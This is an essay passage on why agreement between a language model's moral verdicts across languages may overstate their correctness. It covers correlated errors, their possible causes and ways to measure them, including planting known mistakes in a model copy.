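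Some errors affect several languages but not all of them. If the model uses English as a pivot, for example, it could lose the same distinction in five versions of a story. Or it may misread Indonesian and Vietnamese in the same way. A majority vote across languages would then count one mistake several times, and the correct reading could lose.

### Three causes of common errors

The sceptic attributes correlated errors to shared computation. *Shared Doubt* (2026) offers some support for this on open questions. The researchers trained a probe in a single language to predict from hidden states whether a model's answer is correct, and it also worked in languages it was not trained on, including ones with a different script. The hidden states therefore have something in common when the model is wrong, whatever the language. This common feature could be the difficulty of the question, which would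 also be the same in every language.

A model can make the same error in many languages without any shared computation if its training data contains that error in each language. *ECLeKTic* (2025) points out that a model may have memorized a well-known fact separately in many languages, and would then answer consistently without any transfer between them. A model could memorize a well-known falsehood in the same way.

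Separately trained models can make the same errors even though they have no parameters in common unless one derives from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of exam questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on the first set, where chance is 33 per cent, and 42 per cent on the second, where chance is about 13 per cent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others their answers varied.

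Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after allowing for common developers and designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. This suggests that agreement across languages will not become more informative just because models improve. The errors that remain in a very good model may be the ones it learns from its data in every language.

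Shared post-training is the third cause. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give acceptable answers, often with the same guidelines for every language. The trend Goel and colleagues describe was stronger in models with this training. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judges checked product descriptions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, though models in the same family share data and design as well as post-training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt or training seed did not remove the errors that ten judges shared.

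Some post-training explicitly trains models to agree across languages. *CALM* (2025) asks a model the same question in many languages and trains it to give the most frequent answer in all of them. The paper acknowledges that this answer may not be true. If a model excuses the parents in four languages and condemns them in two, such training would lead it to excuse them in all six, whether or not that is right, and would remove a disagreement that might have prompted someone to investigate. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) also trains for agreement, and reports that agreement rose during training. This does no harm in mathematics, where accuracy can be checked independently, but developers who train for agreement on moral questions can no longer use it as a test.

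Nobody seems to have separated the three causes for moral verdicts. Comparing error overlap in different groups of voters would go some way towards it:

| Voters | Same parameters | Similar training data | Same post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant in six languages | yes | yes | yes |
| The same model before post-training, in six languages | yes | yes | no |
| Assistants from six developers, all in English | no | yes | partly |
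| Six models, each trained on one language only | no | partly | no |

If overlap fell sharply from the first row to the second, post-training would be the likely cause. If it remained high in the last row, the cause would have to be the texts of different cultures or the questions themselves. Because the groups will also differ in accuracy, the comparison needs a measure like $k$ rather than a simple agreement rate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also suggests comparing consistency separately for questions where both answers are right, one is right, or neither is.

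### What counts as an error in a moral verdict

The calculations so far depend on a verdict being right or wrong. Judging a verdict on the paternity story requires a standard, and people disagree about whether there is one standard or several. There is a similar dispute in medicine. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes one camp that treats any difference between languages as an error and another that expects answers to adapt to their setting. It notes that the first camp assumes consistency without proving it. For example, two benchmarks treated Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every language without consulting physicians anywhere else.

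*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) raises the possibility that a question and its translation differ in meaning, in which case different answers to them don't conflict. When the researchers confronted several assistants with their own contradictory answers, none at first defended the answers this way.

People who think each culture's standard settles its own cases should find agreement even less impressive than the sceptic does, because six matching verdicts may mean that the model gave five cultures another culture's answer. People who think there is a single fact about whether the parents did wrong need to know how often the model is wrong, and measuring that requires moral questions with known answers, or something close to them.

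Checking answers against a stronger model would be the quickest method but probably the worst, because the check would miss a moral mistake that both models make. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, also because their mistakes were similar.

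Settled law is a better source of test questions, because a question that names its jurisdiction, such as whether a landlord may do something under Colombian law, has the same answer in Hindi as in Spanish. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has such items with an answer key, and its results show that consensus among models can be misleading. Models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of items, below the best single model at 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Asking one model the same items in six languages would give an estimate of $r$ for that model. But these items test knowledge of rules, and a model could know contract law in every language and still weigh a family's obligations badly.

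Ethical questions with settled answers are closer to the subject of moral agreement. Nearly everyone agrees that mocking a crying child is wrong, so a model that approves of it in one language has made an error. But strong models rarely make such errors. A model with 99 per cent accuracy on 500 questions would make about five errors per language, too few to measure how often it gets the same question wrong in different languages. Harder questions produce more errors, but it is less certain that those answers are wrong.

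Planted errors avoid both problems, because the researcher knows what is wrong from having put it there. No published study seems to have run the test on moral verdicts in this form, but the parts exist:

1. Write a code of conduct for an invented profession, so that no existing text contains the answers and nobody has to corrupt a model's real moral views.
2. Train a copy of the model on the code in one language, with a mistake in some of the rules, and keep a second copy trained on the correct code.
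3. Test both copies in six languages on new cases that are not translations of the training examples.
4. Count the planted mistakes that appear in the training language, and then the ones that appear in all six.

Suppose that 180 of 200 planted mistakes affect verdicts in the training language and that 120 of those affect verdicts in all six languages. Comparing verdicts across languages would then reveal only the other 60, a third of the 180. Repeating the experiment with the faulty rules taught in all six languages at once would imitate shared training data, and teaching them during instruction training would imitate shared post-training.

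The test may plant mistakes too shallowly. A mistake learned from a few thousand training examples may stay tied to the language of those examples, as knowledge edits often do, whereas a norm that a model absorbed from years of human writing would probably affect its answers in more languages. The test would then overstate how many of a model's own moral mistakes disagreement between languages can reveal.
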